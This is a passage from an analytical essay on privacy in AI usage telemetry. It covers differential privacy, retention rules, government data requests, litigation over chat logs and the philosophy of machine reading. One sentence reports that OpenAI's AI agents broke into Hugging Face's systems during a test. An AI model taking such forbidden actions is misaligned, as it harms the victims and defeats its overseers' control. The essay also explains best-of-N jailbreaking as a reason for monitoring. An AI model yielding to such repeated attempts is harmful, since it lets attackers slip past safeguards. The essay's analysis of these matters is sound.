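plus a small δ, which loosens the guarantee slightly by allowing outcomes that the bound with ε alone would rule out. In their experiments, cluster sizes used up 1 and the private construction of the keyword list another 1. They ran Urania at four settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations called LMSYS-Chat-1M. For comparison, they wrote a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic had not released its code. The last column gives the share of the imitation's topics that Urania also found, and the totals include both of the extra units.

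| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| No noise | none | none | no guarantee | 91% |

Even the "high" setting is weak compared with the earlier examples. Including one conversation can make a published result up to 148 times as likely at ε = 5, and up to about 24 million times as likely at ε = 17. These are worst-case bounds, and actual leakage may be far smaller, but a company that advertises differential privacy without giving ε tells its users very little about how much privacy they get.

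Most of the loss comes from the clustering. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues think the private algorithm may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which kinds from their tests. Rare topics seem the most likely to disappear, because they have few conversations to attract a cluster centre and may then fall below the size threshold.

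The noise on the cluster sizes, by contrast, is as small as in the earlier example of 130 users and has little effect on accuracy. A regulator who wants telemetry to count "biological weapons" use has already chosen the category and doesn't need an algorithm to discover it. Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when counting a known activity than when finding out what people are doing. The classifier's errors are still much larger than this noise, as the previous section showed.

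Urania did better in other tests, but those results are harder to interpret. A language model that compared pairs of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored the two kinds separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Some of the private summaries are wrong in ways a person would notice. For example, Urania put a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would care more about this loss of detail.

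The Urania paper also tested for leakage with 100 synthetic conversations, one of which was sensitive and medical. Each system ran 200 times, half of them without the sensitive conversation, to check whether the published summaries revealed its presence. An AUC of 0.5 means detection was no better than guessing, and 1 means it was perfect. Urania scored 0.53 and the imitation of Clio scored 0.58. With 100 runs of each kind, such scores have a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap is not evidence that the two systems differ. The imitation also lacks Clio's minimum sizes and its auditor, so its score doesn't measure Clio itself. The mathematical proof is much better evidence of Urania's privacy than this experiment.

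The proof protects one conversation at a time, although a regular user has many. It also covers only what Urania publishes, and Liu and colleagues say it does not address the risks of collecting the conversations centrally. Google has since used the method on real users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, Google's image tool, to create or edit pictures, often of themselves or their families. A separate Google system, which Lagzdin and Ramage describe, reads conversations inside sealed hardware.

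### The ChatGPT study

OpenAI's approach is simpler, since it sorts messages into categories that people fixed in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. An internal language-model tool called Privacy Filter read each message and removed personal information. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then classified the cleaned message together with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing by itself.

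None of the researchers saw any of the text, before or after cleaning. To check the classifiers, they had people label conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication, and compared those labels with the classifiers' own. This meant nobody had to read the studied users' conversations for the check, but it measured accuracy on a different group of users.

For occupations and education, the study used a stricter arrangement. An outside vendor held the job data for about 130,000 users in a "clean room", a system that runs approved calculations on two companies' data without letting either company see the other's records. Six of the co-authors and the vendor had to approve each query, and the vendor released no figure for a group of fewer than 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would appear under a broader heading such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted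 the data at the end of the study.

OpenAI had to keep the messages in order to classify them. GPT-5 mini came out in August 2025, so the oldest messages were probably more than a year old when the company classified them. The study left out deleted conversations and people who weren't logged in, gave an age under 18, or had opted out of having their messages used for training.

It also left out banned accounts, which makes sense for a study of the economy but would make a count of dangerous use far too low, because it excludes the people the provider has caught. None of its 24 categories, which include translation and cooking and recipes, covers dangerous requests, so a question about growing a pathogen would probably be filed under specific information or how-to advice. At the rate in the earlier worked example, one in 100,000, the sample would contain only about 11 dangerous messages.

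This kind of pipeline works well for measuring common uses. The main results were that about 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with paid work, and that 4.2% of messages over the study period were about computer programming. Small classifier errors do not matter much for shares this large, and the public learned something useful without anyone at OpenAI reading a chat for the purpose.

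### Thirty days of everything

To monitor for safety, Anthropic began keeping text that it had promised some customers not to keep. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of one very capable model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to approved partners. From that day, Anthropic required all prompts and responses for both versions to be kept for 30 days, on its own service and on other companies' clouds.

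The rule affected organisations with zero data retention but not ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the market-research firm Forrester, the rule overrode agreements that companies had already negotiated, and they could opt out only by not using the models.

The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A classifier that checked each request separately could refuse 299 and miss the one that worked, but a program that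 analysed all 300 together would easily detect the attack. The other examples are espionage by governments and data extortion, where a single request may look like routine work.

This reasoning seems sound to me for detection, and it matches the mathematical point about danger spread over several sessions. It also affects counting, because those 300 requests are one attack by one person but could add up to 300 to a monthly total of dangerous interactions. Only someone who had kept the requests, or a record linking them, could correct the total.

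It is weaker as an argument for keeping everyone's text for the same length of time. A provider could instead keep text only when a first classifier found it slightly suspicious, and delete the rest at once. But an espionage campaign can consist of requests that don't look suspicious at all. Anthropic's explanation gives examples but no figures for how often this happens.

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained text. Automated systems scan it, and if they flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud.

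Many businesses reacted by declining to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' general reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The article adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and decides for itself what to flag. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

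OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers, and a day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. The timing doesn't prove that competition forced the change, but Anthropic had itself cited competitive pressure. Forrester also suggested that the 30-day window brought safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility" because it matched a period in a White House order. That connection looks weak, since the order, as Forrester describes it, covers companies sharing new models with the government, not customers' prompts.

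### The terms now in force

In late July, Anthropic's retention rule still had no exception for organisations with zero retention. By late November 2026, the rule applied to six models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos, and had a temporary exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists them, now says that the company keeps prompts and responses for "at least 30 days", where the original announcement said 30 days. Eligible customers may use the three Fable models with zero retention, but only for their own internal business applications, for a limited time, and on terms that Anthropic can change or withdraw. The company describes this as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its planned system for keeping the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls.

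According to the same page, the exception affects only the storage and review of text, while "real-time safety classifiers" and Anthropic's enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic". A law firm that has obtained zero retention for Fable 5.2 can therefore expect Anthropic not to keep its prompts after answering them, but it should still expect them to be classified. A provider could include zero-retention customers in telemetry that simply counts flagged interactions, because the classifiers already process each request. But it couldn't go back and check those customers' flags or connect one of their requests with another.

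### Has anyone published a count of dangerous use?

No AI company or regulator appears to have published a figure for how often people seek help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, with a denominator and a method. Companies have published some neighbouring figures:

| Publisher | Figure | Out of | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users | Conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
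| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions | Sessions in which a safeguard passed a request to a less capable model |
| Anthropic | Number of banned accounts | No denominator | Accounts the company closed |

OpenAI's estimates, covered in the previous section, are the closest to real telemetry, because they have a clear denominator and come from software that looks for defined signs in conversations. With the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues give for July 2025, 0.15% would be about a million people. So a provider can publish an anonymous estimate of something rare and sensitive. The one provider that did so chose mental health, to show how it was improving its care for users.

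Anthropic's 5% is the only one of these figures that concerns weapons and hacking, but readers can learn little about either from it. When someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a safeguard can block the request, send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user so. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions and that it set the safeguard cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. If it happened in 5% of sessions and one session in 100,000 were dangerous, at most one in 5,000 of the diverted sessions would be dangerous. Customers can use the figure to estimate how often the safeguard will interrupt them, which is presumably why Anthropic released it.

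Companies have reasons not to publish these figures. Anthropic's Clio paper mentions competitive pressure, since rivals can learn about a company's customers from usage data. A company that published a weapons count would also attract headlines that competitors who published nothing would avoid. Companies also worry that published figures help attackers, which is why Anthropic refused to publish its cluster numbers. But that concern applies to a detection system's settings, which an attacker could use to stay below the threshold. A yearly total, rounded to the nearest thousand and published with the classifier's measured error rates, would help an attacker much less.

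## From whom does an aggregate figure protect the user?

A published total can hide a user's identity from its readers without hiding anything from the company that did the counting. Trask and colleagues' *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) treats these as separate problems. Output privacy means that the recipient of a result can't work backwards from it to the data. Input privacy means that whoever computes the result learns nothing else from the data. If a teacher reads her pupils' signed questionnaires and announces only the average, the pupils have output privacy from one another but no input privacy from her.

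In the invented March report, output privacy would stop a reader of the figure 412 from working out who sent any of the requests. Input privacy would stop the provider from learning what the requests were about while counting them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) warns that providing both can conflict with the recipient's need to check the result. Trask and colleagues add that somebody always has the authority to change such an arrangement, however well it protects people at the start.

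Differential privacy with a trusted curator gives output privacy only. It offers nothing against an adversary who can open the data set D itself. Suppose a court makes the provider hand over D, which amounts to a procedure with M(D) = D. Let S contain only the real data set. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = 1, but with one person missing the procedure returns something else, so Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = 0. The definition would require

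1 ≤ e^ε × 0,

which is false for every ε. The provider may have added plenty of noise to the published figure, but that noise does not help anyone whose records it also hands over.

### What each observer can learn

Two providers could publish identical reports even if one keeps every conversation and the label its classifier attached, while the other deletes all copies of the text and the label within seconds of counting. Both providers in this example keep ordinary account records such as names, email addresses, payments and login times.

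| Observer | Hidden if the provider keeps the text | Hidden if the provider discards the text |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Names and text, and, with enough noise, whether any one person is in the count | The same |
| A regulator receiving the figures | The same as for the public, until it uses a legal power to demand records | Past text, even after a legal demand |
| The provider's analysts | Names and text, as long as the access rules hold | Past text, whatever the access rules |
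| The provider as an organisation | Nothing | Past text, but not new text as it arrives |
| Police with a warrant | Nothing within the warrant's scope | Past text, but not account records |
| A civil litigant | Whatever the court excludes or tells the provider to remove, such as names | Past text, unless the user has a copy |
| A thief | Nothing in the files the thief can read | Past text, but not text that arrives while the thief has access |

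The public sees the same thing in both cases, so nobody can tell from the published report whether the provider kept the text.

Discarding the conversations is also difficult. A chatbot usually saves a user's history so that she can return to it, and if the history stays on her account, deleting the classifier's copy does little to protect her. The user may have copies too. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which police read a suspect's ChatGPT conversations on his own phone, after he gave them the passcode and permission.

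Most privacy tools for usage research protect users from analysts. The Google researchers who studied image requests with Urania wrote in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* that they could not view individual images or conversations. They call the protection "end-to-end", but it isn't end-to-end encryption, since Google's software still reads the conversations.

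The provider as an organisation can include outside contractors. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that third-party companies review conversations without users' consent. A thief is the simplest case, because access rules and warrants don't stop him. He can't read text that the provider has deleted, or encrypted text without the key.

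### What police need

The state needs closer attention than the other observers because it may both receive the count and have the power to compel disclosure of the underlying records. In the United States, that power depends partly on the Fourth Amendment. The third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in 1976, holds that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. Read broadly, the doctrine would cover anything typed into a chatbot.

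In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The court held that this was a search, because the records were unusually revealing and people don't really choose to share them by carrying a phone. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that no federal court appeared to have decided whether the same protection covers chatbot histories.

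In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain even a short stretch of phone-location data from Google. It said that users don't share such data in the normal sense just by using an app, and compared the data to emails and documents, which a user reasonably views as his own even on Google's servers. Saved chatbot conversations look a lot like those emails and documents, so the ruling strengthens the argument that police also conduct a search when they obtain them from the provider.

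However, *Chatrie* was about location, and Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that Pennsylvania's highest court had already ruled that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Prompts are closer to search queries than to location records. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an article from the University of North Carolina, *Chatrie* casts "serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. Whether chats are protected is still an open question, but the case for protecting them is stronger than it was in May.

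The Stored Communications Act also protects users by specifying what legal process the government needs to get each kind of record from a communications company. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and responses both count as the "contents" of communications, for which police need a warrant. Courts have for years treated what people type into search engines and web forms as contents, even though a computer receives it. Federal agents seem to agree, because one agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI cited the Act, but Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied a template.

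Companies' own policies fill some of the gap. OpenAI says it discloses content to US authorities only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas and court orders, although the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from the company.

Investigators can get a user's name more easily than the text of the user's conversations. OpenAI (2025) accepts a subpoena, which generally doesn't require a judge to find probable cause, for records other than content, such as who holds an account. This is awkward for aggregate telemetry, because the published report leaves out the user's name, which is the part the law protects least. An investigator who can already point to a particular account needs little more to learn whose it is.

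### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

In 2025, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting online with a man who allegedly ran websites for child sexual abuse material. The agent didn't know who he was. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. A judge then signed a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had entered that prompt in April and received the reply the agent had seen.

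*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI apparently answered the warrant with a spreadsheet of data, and that the government has since arrested a suspect. The prompts had nothing to do with the crime, but they were distinctive enough to pick out one account among hundreds of millions.

Lawyers call a demand like this a reverse warrant when the police start with a fact and ask a company who matches it. The Congressional Research Service considers this one a likely example. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, classes it as targeted, because the agents already suspected one person and sought only his chats. A reverse warrant for "every user who asked about anthrax" would include students, novelists and epidemiologists whom the police had no individual reason to suspect. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant, which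 asks for every phone near a crime scene, was a "general warrant" of the kind the Fourth Amendment forbids. According to Best Lawyers, the First Amendment, which protects what people say and read, may be the better defence against a demand for chats.

If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find a list of accounts. Its policy requires requests to unambiguously identify the accounts at issue, but that is the company's own rule, and a court might order something else.

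### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in a year and a half. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
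| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users, but Google's experience suggests they could grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

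Anthropic received far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025 it received two for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It received 20 for non-content data and provided data in seven cases. Governments also asked it seven times to preserve records, covering 29 accounts in total. A preservation request makes a company keep existing data, for example for 90 days, while the police obtain legal process. These requests matter a lot when a provider deletes data on a schedule, because a request on day 29 can save text due for deletion on day 30.

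The United States can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain content, and national security letters to obtain limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reports these demands a year late and only as a wide range, which was "0-99" for 2024.

### Deletion and the *New York Times* case

Civil litigation has so far reached many more people's chats than police warrants have. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles and sought to see what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", as Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) recounts. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The district judge upheld it over OpenAI's objection that it would have to keep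 billions of conversations.

For several months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted, because of a dispute that had nothing to do with those users. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 after the parties agreed to lift it, but OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved. A court could later impose the same duty on a provider that promises to discard text after counting it. The risk is smaller if the provider never logs the text, because the court would then have to order the company to start making records.

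The next dispute was over who would see the logs. The *Times* first asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later asked to search that sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

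National Law Review lists the safeguards that Wang relied on. The request had shrunk from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

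The safeguards are real, and the publishers' lawyers presumably have no interest in anyone's divorce or medical problems. But removing names from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous, as the Sherlock Holmes warrant showed. Anyone who already knows one unusual thing a person typed can recognise the conversation and read the rest.

A litigant who wants one particular person's chats can also ask that person for them. Katten says that a user who can log in and export her history probably "controls" it, so a court can make her produce it in a lawsuit she is party to. Courts have been inconsistent about exceptions. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged. But The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports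 that a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a case. OpenAI (2026) says that it notifies users before disclosing their data in civil cases when the law allows this and the company considers it appropriate.

### When the provider goes to the police

A provider can decide to call the police itself, without a warrant. In late September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" her local sheriff's office, and a message the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, its reviewers read it, and the company told the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* for the news site The Next Web. The woman said she used Claude as a diary.

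Florida's law covers a written threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* suggests that the woman's conversation with Claude may qualify on that basis. If prosecutors agree, the provider's ability to read her messages would be both how the police found out and part of what made the messages a crime, since a diary kept in a drawer would not have met the definition.

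This was at least the third Claude conversation to reach police since August. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI alerted them to queries about shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, Anthropic reported a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but police made no arrest. OpenAI reported a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

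In the best-known case, the provider stayed silent. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, OpenAI had found the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and banned it. The newspaper says the company did not tell the police because the account hadn't met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company discovered a second account only after police named the killer. SeekYourSounds, a Canadian site, reports that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention what it knew.

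The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town and that the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". By then OpenAI had changed its rules. It says it would have sent the messages to the police under the new rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to warn anyone.

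OpenAI had defended its old threshold on the grounds that a police visit can distress the account holder. The concern has some merit, because most people who write something violent to a chatbot will never act on it, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous as well as frightening. But the legal pressure is now mostly towards telling the police more. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In a separate suit over the same attack, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

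Telemetry becomes more complicated if courts decide that a provider has such a duty once it knows enough, because a provider that has counted 412 biological-weapons requests will find it hard to claim that it knew nothing about them. It could protect itself by reporting more people by name or by looking less carefully, but either would defeat the purpose of an anonymous count.

Companies don't publish good figures for these referrals. Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests for late 2025, but it leaves out cases that Anthropic reported on its own initiative. OpenAI, however, says it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, more than 800 times the number of content requests it received from governments. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. So at least in that category,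 the authorities get far more information about users from providers' own checks than from police requests.

### From a rising count to a name

Suppose the biological-weapons count in the invented report rises from 412 in March to 1,240 in April. It would be the receiving agency's job to ask why. The provider finds that 800 of the requests came from one account. Even if it tells the agency this without naming anyone, the agency now knows that there is a single person to look for. A prosecutor can subpoena the name on the account and then ask a judge for a warrant to read the conversations. None of these steps breaks a promise that the published statistics would be anonymous.

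The police investigation in *Chatrie* worked in a similar way. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police asked Google for anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google produced records for 19 users without names. Officers picked nine who looked interesting and received more of their movements, still without names. They then chose three and got their names and phone numbers, including Chatrie's. Justice Jackson objected in a concurring opinion that no judge had supervised the narrowing. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

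A provider that keeps labels linked to accounts can do the same. Without asking for the text of any conversation, the police could request a list of accounts that the classifier labelled "biological weapons" in April and claim that the list is only metadata. But the Stored Communications Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and such a label describes what a conversation was about. The police should therefore need a warrant for the list, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

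Such a list would be dangerous because fewer than one flag in 100 was correct in the earlier worked example. A judge should not find probable cause on that basis. If a second classifier raised the share of correct flags to about half, the list would be much more persuasive. That improvement would make the count worth publishing, but it would also make the labels behind the count more useful to the police.

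Governments have already issued compulsory demands to AI companies over safety concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. California's attorney general opened an investigation and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that several states had subpoenaed the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users. These demands were about the company's conduct, and neither account mentions a request for users' names. But a sudden jump in a count of weapons-related use would be at least as good a reason to investigate.

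A telemetry law could forbid the agency from passing on its figures for criminal investigations, but the police could still read a published report and go to the provider themselves. The provider can protect past users more reliably by not keeping the link between label and account. Google did something similar in July 2025, when it moved users' location histories from its servers to their own devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

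However, deleting past text doesn't protect what a user writes later. Police who want that future text generally need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than a search warrant. But a provider that already classifies everything would have little technical difficulty in complying, because it would only have to stop deleting one account's text.

### Small categories

The count sometimes exposes somebody without any legal process, mostly because people who use statistics want them broken down. If the agency asks for the 412 requests by US state and by ten industries, the table has 500 cells and an average of less than one request in each. A count of 1 for pharmaceuticals in Wyoming may identify the only drug company in the state that uses the service.

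The usual remedy is to leave out small cells, as Clio does with small clusters. This fails if a reader can work out the missing figure by subtraction. If a report hides the figure for pharmaceuticals but gives a total of 412, and the figures for the nine other industries add up to 409, the hidden figure is 3. Subtraction also works across months. If a laboratory announces that it switched to another provider in May, and the count for its industry falls from 7 to 0, its competitors can guess that it was responsible for the 7, but they will probably not guess that it was studying vaccines.

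Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction from revealing an individual, but it protects a firm less well, because a guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k people. At ε = 1, a laboratory with 20 users has a bound of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is practically no protection. To protect the whole laboratory at ε = 1, the provider would have to treat all 20 people as one contributor. If each person can add one to the count, the noise must have a scale of 20, and the published figure would usually fall within 60 of the true one. That error is tolerable in a national total of 412, but it would make a figure for a single industry useless. Protecting a firm with 5,000 users would take so much noise that even the national total would be meaningless, unless the provider capped how much any one firm could add to the count.

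Another solution is to publish ranges, as Anthropic does for national security demands. A reader who sees "0-99" can't tell whether the government made no demands or 99, so the figure poses little risk to anyone counted in it. But if a regulator received counts of weapons requests in the same form, it would not notice a rise from 3 to 90.

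## Does it matter if a program does the reading and no person looks?

A provider can classify ten million interactions without any employee seeing one of them. The American judge Richard Posner gave the best-known argument that this leaves everyone's privacy intact. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), he defended the National Security Agency's monitoring of people in the United States outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs such spying. His central claim was that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy".

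Intelligence agencies collect far more than people can read, so computers first search the material for names, addresses and phone numbers that may be useful. Posner argued that a computer is not a sentient being, so at this stage nobody has learned anything. He thought the search even protected privacy, because it kept officers from reading most of the material. He thought the only valid reason to stop them from reading what remained was fear that officials would use it to blackmail or intimidate political opponents, and that the American government leaked too much to hide such abuse for long. David Omand, a former head of the British agency GCHQ, made a similar argument in the *Guardian*. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* quotes him as writing that "these computers are not conscious beings" and that a human sees only legally requested material.

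Sifting by computer exposes fewer people than having officers read everything, but no agency has enough officers to do that. Murphy (2017), a legal scholar, notes that huge amounts of data can overwhelm the people who have to interpret them, and that algorithms appear to offer a solution. If nobody could have read the material without the computer, the computer has made the surveillance possible. Similarly, no chatbot provider could hire enough people to read 200 million interactions a month, but, as Clio's costs showed, a program can do it cheaply.

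### The unopened diary

The philosopher Kevin Macnish agrees with Posner about privacy but not about the surveillance. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), he imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She hands it back and says she kept it shut. He argues that he lost control of the diary but no privacy, because nobody read it. On this account, people lose privacy only when someone actually gains access to their information. A government that collects emails and never opens them has not violated anyone's privacy, though it may have harmed people in other ways.

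It is less clear whether a program that processes the diary has opened it. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, use "weak access" for merely acquiring information and "strong access" for perceiving or understanding it. They report that Macnish later argued that only observation by another human is a matter of privacy. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, defend a similar view by comparing a neighbour with the neighbour's cat. Most people don't mind if the cat watches them through a window, because it can't attach meaning to what it sees or form an opinion of them. Elliott and Soifer treat AI systems like the cat.

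The comparison to a cat was easier to accept for software that searched for phone numbers. In Clio's first step, a language model reads a conversation and states what the user wanted, which a cat can't do. Register and colleagues say that AI agents may be capable of strong access relatively soon if understanding is enough for it, but that this is less likely if it takes conscious experience. So Posner's test, which is whether the machine is sentient, may still excuse a classifier that understands what it reads. This is a problem for telemetry, because a program has to understand more of the text to tell a novelist's question about anthrax from a poisoner's than to find the word "anthrax".

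Register and colleagues also point out that if AI systems can't gain strong access, and the company keeps the text secure, people could get therapy or medical advice without anyone knowing what they said.

### Control and the power to look

Macnish treats Julie Inness as the most thorough defender of the opposite view. Inness defines privacy as a person's control over the division between the public and private parts of her life. In one of her examples, a woman hides under the bed when a peeping Tom comes to the window. He doesn't see her, but Inness thinks he has still invaded her privacy by forcing her to hide. Macnish replies that everyday language is imprecise. The man has looked into a private space but learned nothing private about her, and a threat to someone's privacy can be wrong without violating it.

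Applying the control view to a chatbot takes an extra step, because the user, like the man who hired a translator, chose to hand over the text but not to have it tallied. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Register and colleagues summarise, explains this more precisely. Information has to move in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Whether it fits depends on who sends it, who receives it, what it is about and the terms on which it is shared. A telemetry law would add a recipient and change the terms. Nissenbaum would weigh that change against the purposes it serves, including public safety, so telemetry could still be justified.

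Macnish and Inness disagree less about harm than about what "privacy" means. In another version of the coffee-shop story, the stranger hasn't read the diary, but she sees the owner's worried face, pretends that she has and demands £100,000. He has lost no privacy, but he faces the same blackmail as if she had read it. Macnish compares this to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which the inmates can't see whether the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is. The power to look can control people even when nobody uses it. Macnish concludes that collecting information can do more harm than reading it.

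He also explains why the risk matters, using a table by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff that sorts risks by who bears the cost, who benefits and who decides. While I hold my own diary, I do all three. If a stranger takes it, she decides and benefits, and I bear the cost. Under a telemetry law, the user would bear the risk of a leak or a false flag, the public would benefit, and a legislature or company would decide. That is better than a stranger taking the diary, but the user still has no say in a risk she bears.

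A review of Posner's later work in the New York Review of Books describes him as thinking that computer analysis of phone calls is no great intrusion as long as people know the computer is only looking for terrorists. Chatbot users have no such assurance, because the provider can edit the list of categories its classifier looks for.

### Do people hold back?

If scanning makes people afraid to ask legitimate questions, it does harm even if no person reads the messages. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, asserts that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves. The best evidence comes from before chatbots, when Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 showed the public how much the NSA was collecting.

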